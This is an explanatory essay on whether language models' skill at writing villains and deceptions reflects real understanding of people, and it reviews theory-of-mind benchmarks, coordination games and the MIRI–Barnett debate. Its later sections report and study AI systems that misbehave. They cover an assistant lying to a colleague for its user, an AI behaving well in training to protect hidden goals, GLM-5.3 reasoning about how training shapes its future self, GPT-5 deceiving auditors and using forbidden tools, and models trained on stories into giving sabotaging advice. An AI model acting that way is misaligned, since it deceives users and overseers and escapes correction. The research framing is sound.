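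| Model | Playing paragons | Playing villains | Planting false beliefs | Answering questions about the same false beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 2.75 | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.54 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.20 | 2.53 | 36% | 81% |

The last column counts against the simplest form of the first explanation. To pass, a model had to answer every question about a finished scene correctly, including who was wrong about what. All three models usually passed, so they could generally follow a deception that someone else had planned.

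Planning a deception was much harder for these three models, and post-training doesn't obviously explain why. The task involved moving a laptop, which is a fairly harmless act. The models may still have been reluctant to mislead Olivia, but GPT-5 had also been through post-training and did far better. The three models probably had a real weakness in planning, which could lead them to write an open argument where a story needs a subtle scheme.

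If poor planning were the main reason their villains were weak, though, the best planner's score should drop the least when it switches from paragons to villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best planner of the three, but its score dropped the most. Gemini was the worst planner and played the best villains. Three models are too few to show a pattern, and their villain scores are close together. GPT-5 would be a more useful test case, because poor planning would be an unlikely explanation if its villains were weak too.

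### Before and after post-training

Comparing the same network before and after post-training could explain the morals in AI stories, and it would be a better test here too. Both versions would play the same heroes and schemers. If only the earlier version wrote a convincing Maeve, post-training would be the cause. If neither could, the network probably never learned to represent a schemer well enough, or the researchers had not found the right way to ask. The heroes are needed for comparison because post-training may change how well a model plays every character.

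Jun and colleagues came close to this using OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers release versions from successive stages of training. Each scene had three characters, and a language model scored OLMo out of 100 for how faithfully it played them.

| Stage of post-training | Mostly moral characters | Mostly immoral characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After training on examples of good answers | 15.88 | 13.44 |
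| After training to prefer the better of two answers | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| After training on problems with checkable answers | 15.24 | 7.58 |

Preference training roughly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters but barely affected its fidelity to moral ones. Before that training, the gap between the two was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that post-training makes the model worse at playing villains. But the earliest version had already had some post-training and played both kinds of character badly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could ever play a villain well.

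Jun and colleagues also restored some of the lost fidelity to immoral characters in two other models without retraining them. The model calculated its probabilities for each next token twice, once with the full character description and once with the immoral parts removed. The method then boosted the tokens that the full description made more likely. Fidelity rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in one model and from 15.78 to 24.38 in the other. This could work only because the models already connected the immoral traits with suitable things to say, which favours the second explanation.

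Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied versions of a smaller OLMo model from before any post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they report finding a pattern of activity associated with evil after 0.22% of the model's initial training. Strengthening that early pattern still made the finished model behave worse. Post-training weakened the effect, mostly at the preference stage, but did not remove it. Their example of an evil reply, though, is advice to take the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and return it empty, which is malicious but much simpler than Iago's plotting.

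Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. About 20% of sentences in the human originals expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the model's continuations before post-training and 7.5% after it. Post-training clearly suppressed conflict, but the model had started at more than twice the human rate.

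Claude's Maeve was not nice at all, which doesn't fit well with the idea that post-training simply makes villains too nice. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary aggression. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a similar conflict. Assistants learn to explain ambiguity and avoid misleading the user, while a novelist often needs to withhold information and let characters act on false beliefs. The project started from a model without assistant training for that reason, but this was a design choice and not a test. Open aggression may also just be easier to write, because a character can hurl insults without the writer tracking what anyone suspects.

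In longer stories, models seem able to know a character well and to lie when the role calls for it, but they rarely carry a plot through to its end. In *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models played the characters of 40 stories from partway through. In interviews during the story, the characters consistently gave answers that fitted their descriptions. But only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. Most often, the characters kept their aims, avoided irreversible moves and waited. Yet when a description called for crossing a line, for example by force, theft or deception, five of the six models did so about four times in five.

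Restraint also depends on the model. In *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), three models played a menacing game character who was supposed to respect the player's safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to drop the role, while the other two, both open-weight, stayed menacing even when the simulated player signalled distress. A model that drops the role may understand the villain well but put the player first.

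The second explanation is better supported for malice, because models clearly represent more of it than they express after post-training. The question is still open for scheming, because none of these experiments had a model without post-training play a schemer, and the three models in both studies often failed to plan a deception even when it didn't require saying anything wicked. A villain who is too mild is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand people. A villain who gives away her own secret, as Claude's Maeve did, is stronger evidence, because she could have kept it without saying anything cruel.

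## Whether skill with characters carries over to reasoning about people

Premise 3 is that anything that models characters' minds also understands what real people intend. Most tests of social reasoning are a poor check on this premise because the people in them are invented too. A model that predicts where Sally will look for her marble has shown that it can reason about a character somebody else made up, which is closer to reading a story than to dealing with a person. The tests are still useful because they separate skills that a finished story combines, such as knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do. A few recent tests also give the model a partner or an opponent.

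### Familiar stories and new ones

The early dispute was about false-belief tasks. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, recount that Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 specially written tasks and suggested from the results that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that trivial changes to such tasks made the models fail. One such change would be to make Anne's box out of glass, so that Sally could see the marble as she came in. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five types of task, and in 2025 Dunbar co-wrote a paper entitled *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. According to Sohail and colleagues, models often match or outperform people on story-based tests, but simple modifications still cause them to make mistakes.

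One reason may be that the original stories were in the models' training data. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a program that generates new stories. Its characters walk in and out of rooms and see each other only when they are in the same place. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 both scored 100% on a five-event version of the Sally and Anne story. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. So the models had learned something more general than one famous story, but less than their perfect scores suggested. Twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96% on StorySim's questions about beliefs.

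Some of StorySim's questions are harder, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. Getachew and Saparov also asked for the same fact without mentioning anyone's thoughts: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go? Every model did much better on this second version. The hard part is therefore working out that the question about thoughts can be reduced to the one about rooms. On the version about thoughts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 scored within 9 points of each other, although they are two years apart.

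### Knowing what someone thinks and predicting what they will do

Explicit theory of mind is the ability to say correctly what someone believes, wants or feels, and applied theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to predict, judge or influence what the person does. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests both with two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might give the answer away.

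Here is an invented item in the same style. The yoghurts on the top shelf have gone mouldy under their lids. Dana puts one in her basket and walks to the till. In October 2026 Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, reported how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, does on each kind of question:

| Question | Right answer | Kind of theory of mind | Llama's score |
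| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Dana know the yoghurt is mouldy? | No | Explicit | 99.4% |
| Will she pay for it or complain about it? | Pay for it | Applied (behaviour) | 28.9% |
| She paid for it. Was that reasonable? | Yes | Applied (judgement) | 26.2% |

Llama got about seven in ten of the behaviour questions wrong. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of each kind right. Something was therefore steering Llama towards the wrong answer, even though its average of 51.5% is close to chance. In the example, it would predict that Dana complains about the mould just after answering that she didn't know about it. Saxena and colleagues found that some errors reflect the model's knowledge of the world instead of the character's knowledge. Another small model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, got only 3.1% of the judgement questions right, so it faulted nearly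 every character for failing to act on information they didn't have.

The 99.4% score may overstate the model's ability. If the character is always unaware of something, as the benchmark's design implies, a model could get full marks on the first question by always answering "no".

Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it further, to 69.7%. This suggests that the model had some of the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. Saxena and colleagues do not conclude that it had all the knowledge it needed, because each of these aids also supplies information. Showing Llama an answered question about a similar situation raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%. The model predicted more often that Dana would pay, but it also blamed her more often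 for paying.

In another benchmark, DynToM, characters' mental states change from scene to scene. Llama could make little use of a table listing all those states. Even with the table, it answered only 22% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give about 13%.

A gap like this would matter a great deal in fiction, where authors usually show what characters believe through what they do. An author rarely has to state that Dana doesn't know about the mould, but does have to show her paying as if nothing were wrong. A model that behaved as Llama did on the test would write a customer who complains about something she hasn't seen, and readers would notice. A story in which characters consistently act on their own mistaken beliefs is therefore better evidence than a correct answer to the first question, though it is still only evidence about characters.

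Saxena and colleagues tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and leave open whether the gap exists in frontier models. The closest evidence is in *Jev-ToM*, where Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) mainly studied another type of model but also gave SimpleToM questions to some recent language models. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 55.2%. These totals combine the three kinds of question. A model would get Luna's score by answering every question about mental states correctly and about a quarter of the rest, but other combinations would give the same total.

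Neither of the newer models is among the strongest now available. The set-up also clearly affects the results, since the same version of Llama scored 65.3% in this study, well above its average in the other. Frontier models may therefore not share Llama's gap, but their greater skill at mathematics and programming doesn't show that they have closed it.

### Telling the model what a character doesn't know

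Reminders are one kind of perspective-taking prompt, which tells a model to consider a character's point of view before it answers. Another, SimToM, has the model delete every event the character missed and then answer from what is left. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) leaves the story intact and has the model state what the character does and doesn't know.

In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves the front yard. Owen then moves the radish to a bottle. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 also deleted the sentence that put the radish in the crate, even though Liam had seen it there, and wrongly said he would look in the bottle. With Jeon and Lee's newer prompt, it wrote that Liam didn't know about the move and gave the right answer. In a sample of 50 questions, the model treated something the character knew as unknown to them in 30% of cases with SimToM and 6% with Jeon and Lee's prompt.

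The gains can be large. FANToM is a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, missing part of what the others say. On its false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 52.5% without help, 79.6% with SimToM and 91.5% with the newer prompt. Telling it to think step by step raised its score to 76.8%, which accounts for well over half of the total gain. Much of the original problem was therefore that the model answered too quickly. Newer models often reason before they answer, so they may need less prompting.

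The newer prompt helps more with questions about what characters know than with questions about how they feel. On OpenToM, a benchmark that covers both, it raised GPT-3.5's score on one set of questions about where characters think things are from 43.9 to 85.4 out of 100. The score on questions about characters' attitudes to what others have done rose only from 41.0 to 52.1. Jeon and Lee note that many of the attitude questions assume the character saw everything, so there is no missing knowledge to bring to the model's attention.

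A novelist could use the same kind of note. In Zhang and Davis's version of Red Riding Hood, a line such as "Red does not know that the Wolf plans to eat her" might have prevented Red's suspicious remark that she sensed no danger.

Such notes are harder to write about real people. Readers of Liam's story know exactly when he left the yard. Someone giving advice about a colleague's odd email usually has no record of which meetings the colleague missed, and has to infer what the colleague knows from the email itself. A model could be excellent at drawing conclusions from a complete list of events and still be poor at inferring what someone knows without one.

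### Goals and intentions

Premise 3 is about intentions, while most of the tests so far are about knowledge and belief. StorySim includes some questions about goals. In one story, Frank goes into a room, then the hallway, then another room, and Bob turns up shortly after him each time, while other people wander about. The question is whom Bob is trying to follow. Of the four kinds of task that Getachew and Saparov compared, this was the hardest for every model. The easiest was the plain belief question, such as where Bob thinks Alice is.

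People seem to find this sort of inference easy, at least when they can watch what happens. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a chase in the movements of cardboard shapes. But the twelve students answered only questions about beliefs, so it isn't clear how much harder they would find the inference if they had to make it from a list of room changes.

Inferring a goal also means working from actions back to an aim, whereas an author usually starts with the aim, deciding that Bob is following Frank and then moving Bob from room to room. A model could therefore be good at giving characters believable aims but poor at recognizing the aims of others.

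CogToM covers intentions more broadly. It has 8,513 questions in 46 tasks adapted from or inspired by psychology, and Tong and colleagues tested 22 models on it, the newest from late 2025. Seven of the tasks are about intentions. In these, for example, models have to take a hint, say what someone was trying to do when an action failed, or distinguish the aims of two people who caused an accident together. The best models scored over 80% overall, but Tong and colleagues identify one intention task, Harmful Intention, as a general weakness of the models.

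That task asks whether the harm a person meant to do matches the harm they did. For example, a poisoner who puts sugar in a rival's tea by mistake intends harm but causes none, while a host who serves a nut cake without knowing about the rival's allergy causes harm by accident. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish what the person believed from what happened, as in the judgement questions about Dana. The task is hard but clear enough that two human annotators gave the same answer 93% of the time. They disagreed more often when predicting what a character would do next, giving the same answer 77% of the time.

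Models did best on emotions, desires and figurative or insincere speech, where most scores were between 80% and 95%. In one item, a boy forces a smile and laughs along as his teacher reads out his grammatical mistakes to the class. GPT-5.1 answered 96% of such questions about hidden emotions correctly. It scored only 62% on a task that children usually master earlier, which tests whether people know things they haven't seen. Tong and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that models learn patterns of language and lack grounding in perception.

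One would expect this reversal from a system that learned about people partly from novels. Novelists often describe embarrassed people laughing, but they rarely explain that someone who hasn't opened a box doesn't know what is in it. If that is the cause, skill with characters does carry over to new cases, but only where fiction makes such things explicit. GPT-5.1 may also have had a slight advantage, because it drafted most of the questions before human experts checked them.

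### Playing with a partner

In all these tests, the model observes people rather than interacting with them. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2024 that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they don't measure whether a model adapts to a real partner. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) adopts their distinction between literal theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting what others think and do, and functional theory of mind, which is using those inferences to make sensible decisions. A model that predicts your next move in rock-paper-scissors but keeps playing the move that loses to it has literal but not functional theory of mind.

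Rocca and colleagues tested the second with a game about Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice that people who can't communicate are likely to agree on, because each expects the other to expect it. Two friends who lose each other at a fair might both go back to the entrance. In the game, two copies of the same model each choose one of four words and win only if they choose the same one. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

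| What the players know | Best word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor has to give way |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

Both players always learn from the prompt who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, chose the best word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. It struggled with the third kind unless it was prompted to consider what the other player would do given what each of them knew. Most of the other models succeeded in only 20–30% of games of the second kind, though this is still above the one in sixteen expected if both players chose at random. The tailor usually failed to account for what the surgeon didn't know and chose "fabric"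 or "stitches".

In many failed games, the models correctly worked out what each player knew but still chose badly. The same gap between explicit and applied theory of mind also appears, then, when a model has to make its own decision.

When neither player knows the other's job, a word other than "bicycle" can be a defensible choice. A tailor might notice that two of the words suggest a surgeon and choose "stitches". But in most of the failures, at least one player chose the word for its own trade, which a guess about the partner wouldn't explain. Gemini's near-perfect record also comes from ten games for each combination of prompt and condition, and Gemini wrote the word lists. Above all, each model played a copy of itself, which should be the easiest partner to predict because it shares the model's habits and associations.

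Sohail and colleagues' games required models to adapt to an opponent over many rounds. In one, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adjusted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, who thought they were facing a real person. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it matched the human players when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

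Better predictions only partly explain what looks like another success for perspective-taking prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the prompt, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. Without the prompt, some models hardly varied their choices. DeepSeek's model chose to work in about 1% of rounds, and almost any change to that pattern would have helped.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, and it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse. This is good evidence that a language model can adapt to another player without special prompting, which answers part of Riemer's objection.

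These studies leave part of the question unanswered. The opponents in these games were algorithms, and the partners in the word game were copies of the model, so neither study tested a model with a live person. Every player's aim is also fixed, either to win points or to match words, so the player never has to find out what the other wants. OpenAI's o3 did very badly at that in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game. Rocca and colleagues propose running the word game with two people and then with a person and a model, where a partner's associations would be less predictable than a copy's.

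### Whether better storytellers understand people better

None of these studies compares a model's fiction with its reasoning about people, but GPT-5.4 appears in both kinds of research. Of the five models whose stories Russell and colleagues analysed, it was the most likely to subvert expectations, which takes some control over what readers wrongly believe. On StorySim's tasks, though, it did worse than Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google. One model isn't enough to show whether the two skills go together, and StorySim's puzzles about rooms are very different from reasoning about real people.

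A direct test would have a dozen or more models write stories full of secrets and misunderstandings, and count how often a character acts on something they couldn't know. The same models would then predict what people did next in real situations. The two scores would probably rise together, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Researchers would therefore have to check whether a model's story score predicts its score on real people any better than, for example, its mathematics score does.

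Researchers could get stronger evidence by training one copy of a model on extra novels and another on the same amount of text with little about people in it. If the first copy wrote more convincing characters than the second but predicted real people no better, its new skill would not have carried over to reasoning about real people.

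## Understanding what people intend and acting on it

Iago understands Othello better than anyone else in the play. He knows what Othello values, predicts how the handkerchief will affect him, and uses this knowledge to destroy him. A language model could likewise know exactly what real people intend and still not do what they want.

### One request, three tasks

Suppose Ruth is late with a report and her colleague Dan keeps emailing to ask for it. She tells an AI assistant that can send emails for her, "Get Dan off my back about the report."

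| Task | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- |
| Infer what Ruth means | It works out that she wants a few quiet days to finish the report and wants to stay on honest, friendly terms with Dan |
| Predict what people will do | It expects Dan to stop asking if he thinks the report is finished, and Ruth not to check her sent messages |
| Be moved to do what Ruth wants | It fails, because it tells Dan that Ruth finished the report yesterday and a lawyer is checking it |

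Dan stops emailing. If someone had asked the assistant beforehand whether Ruth would approve of the lie, it would have said no. An honest message asking for time until Thursday would have taken just as much understanding of both people. The assistant might have chosen the lie because its developers had rewarded it when requests needed no follow-up.

Being moved here means that what Ruth wants affects what the assistant does, even when something else would earn a higher score and nobody would notice. It doesn't have to involve feelings.

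An assistant can also fail at this without a competing aim. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from letting that knowledge affect the choice. After a long struggle with an obstacle, a model may give little weight to consequences it could explain if asked. If Dan had ignored four polite requests for more time, the assistant might lie in the fifth message just because it had come to treat Dan as the obstacle. This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, except that here the model is choosing its own action.

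### Whether understanding answers an old worry

The assistant could also have taken Ruth literally and blocked Dan's address. People who worried about AI used to illustrate the danger with mistakes of this kind. In a 2007 parable by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be further from the middle of it, and a wish-granting device throws her out. Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, which may not match what people intended. He later compared such a machine to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

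Language models rarely make such mistakes. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concludes that MIRI's researchers should now expect making AI safe to be easier than they once thought. The argument is about specifying what people value in a form a computer can use, and Barnett does not accuse the researchers of predicting that AI would misunderstand people. Understanding alone would not be enough, because a machine could understand human values perfectly but lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, however, usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good, and Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Programmers could then give an AI the much simpler goal of scoring well by those judgements, instead of writing down everything people care about.

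Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of, and that he thinks the hard part is getting it to want those things. Human wishes are complex, and he argues that all of that complexity has to get into the machine's preferences. In his view, better predictions help with this no more than smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what anyone gained by consulting GPT-4, since programmers could always have consulted a person. Another commenter answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas an AI built from a language model could draw on its own understanding at every step.

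The older writings partly support both sides. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose programmers want it to produce smiles. The AI suggests injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. Later it thinks of altering people's brains instead, but realises that the programmers would object and change its goals, so it keeps behaving reassuringly. This AI understands its programmers well enough to deceive them, so Yudkowsky was worried about more than misunderstanding. But Barnett also quotes MIRI, which wrote in a research agenda that it was implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. So MIRI did once present specification as an obstacle, and language models have made that obstacle look smaller.

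The two returned to the argument in 2024. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can put a judgement of what is good directly into a machine. He said something physical has to deliver it, such as a person who presses a button when satisfied, and a powerful AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected people to stay in control of this process, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and other software can help them check. Their disagreement was now about how well people can supervise machines more capable than themselves, and GPT-4's good answers to ethical questions do little to settle it.

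Yudkowsky's side has a strong argument for treating understanding and motivation separately. Evidence can correct a model's false beliefs, but it doesn't correct bad preferences. A model that misjudges how Dan will reply makes a bad prediction, and training penalises the error. Caring about Ruth doesn't improve any of its predictions, so developers have to reward caring separately, and they can reward only the behaviour they see. The MIRI agenda makes a similar point about evolution, noting that people know sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

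*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* has a good reply to the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection could not aim our ancestors' motives directly at spreading genes, because they had no concept of it. AI developers work with systems that learn early what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". The essay argues that although a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, learning the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

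A year later, Barnett restated the case in terms of behaviour, arguing that language models usually do what users meant, which takes more than knowing what they meant. This is the right kind of evidence for the third task, but it comes from everyday use, where satisfying the user and doing what the user wants nearly always require the same action. The two can differ, as they do in Ruth's case, where she would have been satisfied at least until Dan asked her about the lawyer.

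### Whose aims they are

When a language model writes Iago's speeches, it produces detailed plans to ruin people. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that this need not be a sign of malice, because a network trained to predict text continues a dialogue as the character described in it would. The character can have beliefs and aims, but in their view the network has none of its own.

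In one of their examples, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One customer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. The model has to understand what each customer knows to play the part well, but on this account only the character wants to cheat them.

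The network doesn't even settle on one character in advance. Suppose someone plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up and asks what object it was thinking of. The chatbot names one that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think it handles characters the same way, keeping many possible ones open and ruling some out as the conversation goes on. The game is weaker evidence that the network has no aims, since a person can improvise a story without knowing how it ends and still want to please the audience. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could easily fix its object in advance by writing it down in hidden notes, like those current models often make.

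They take much of this picture from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus. Janus argues that a system trained to predict text can simulate characters with any aims, and will foil a character's plans if the story requires it. In *Othello*, the same network would write both Iago's plot against Cassio and Desdemona's pleas on his behalf. It can't be motivated by both characters' conflicting aims, so its skill at writing either one is little evidence of what motivates it.

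However, Shanahan and colleagues were describing networks trained only on prediction. They say it is unclear how well the account fits models after post-training, because the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down. Post-trained models also write weak villains, which suggests that they no longer take on every character equally readily.

More recent work keeps the idea of role-play but treats the assistant as a character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. On the view it describes, a network learns many personas from its training text, and post-training builds the assistant out of fragments of them. The assistant's values come from those fragments, which may include some its developers never intended.

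*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for this character inside the network by comparing the network's activity when a model plays different characters and locating the assistant among them. In one conversation, the model drifted so far from the assistant character that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a set range reduced the problem. If this account is right, whether Ruth can trust the assistant depends on what that character wants and whether the model stays in character while dealing with Dan.

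### When a character shapes conduct

Shanahan and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a model can do real harm while playing a part. If a model with access to email or a bank account plays a swindler, its victims can lose real money. They also worry that a model could act out one of the many stories in its training data about machines that turn on people to save themselves.

Stories can also change the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting. The adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice, much as Iago does after Othello passes him over for promotion.

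After this training, the model talked to simulated users about everyday problems that were not in the stories. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but when the user insulted it partway through, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on stories without sabotage. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave cautious advice at first but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

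A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* is more relevant to mental states because its stories never stated the trait. In one set, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. For example, one helper's fingers pause over the keys. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference outright. A model trained on the remaining stories became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone.

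The model may have inferred what the helpers felt and adopted the feeling as its own preference, or it may have learned to avoid spreadsheets because they kept appearing next to unpleasant descriptions. Another result makes it less likely that this association is the full explanation. The researchers trained models on a mixture of stories in which helpful characters responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees, but it was more likely to copy the dismissive characters when a prompt told it to be unhelpful. So whether a model copies a behaviour depends partly on what kind of character shows it, and a villain who seems kind and well informed may influence an assistant more than one who rants.

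This weakens the claim that a villain's aims belong only to the villain, but it applies more to training on stories than to writing them. Writing an Iago for a user does not change the model's parameters. The stories in the experiment were also very repetitive and had little plot, unlike the mix of fiction that models normally learn from. Within a single conversation, the greater risk is that the model gradually drifts from the assistant's character during a long role-play.

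### What models work out about the people they deal with

Developers are real people with intentions, and models have begun to reason about them. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman, two researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, described transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more common. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training.

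In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. It was therefore attempting all three tasks with its developers in Ruth's place. It inferred what they intended, predicted what training would do and considered both when deciding how to act. If it was right about their intentions, they would probably welcome the result.

A model could also use the same reasoning to protect goals that its developers would hate. It might behave well during training so that training leaves those goals unchanged, then pursue them afterwards, like the AI in Yudkowsky's story about smiles. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3 developed the habit while it was being rewarded for results in training, which led it to think harder and harder about how it would be scored. That would be less reassuring than a wish to do what its developers want, because a model can care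 about its score without caring about the people who set it. We can't tell from its notes which it was, because we can't assume that a model's reasoning is as frank as Iago's soliloquies, in which he tells the audience what he is really planning.

Models can also misread what their testers intend. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly realise that this is a safety test but wrongly decide that the testers will reward it for following every instruction. OpenAI's o3 had a related weakness in the persuasion game, when it had to find out what the other player wanted.

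In other cases, a model seems to understand people well and act against what they want. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It did such things less often than o3. GPT-5 was good at planting false beliefs in the laptop experiment, so a poor grasp of what other people know is unlikely to explain its lies to the auditors. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how much it deceived. This fits the role-play account, since a model told that only one goal matters may be playing someone who would lie for it.

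Anthropic has collected cases from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In some, the model acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Steering a colleague successfully takes some understanding of how that person will react. In others, the model does what the user asks, but the request is harmful. An assistant that cared only about what Ruth wanted would likewise have lied to Dan if she had asked it to.
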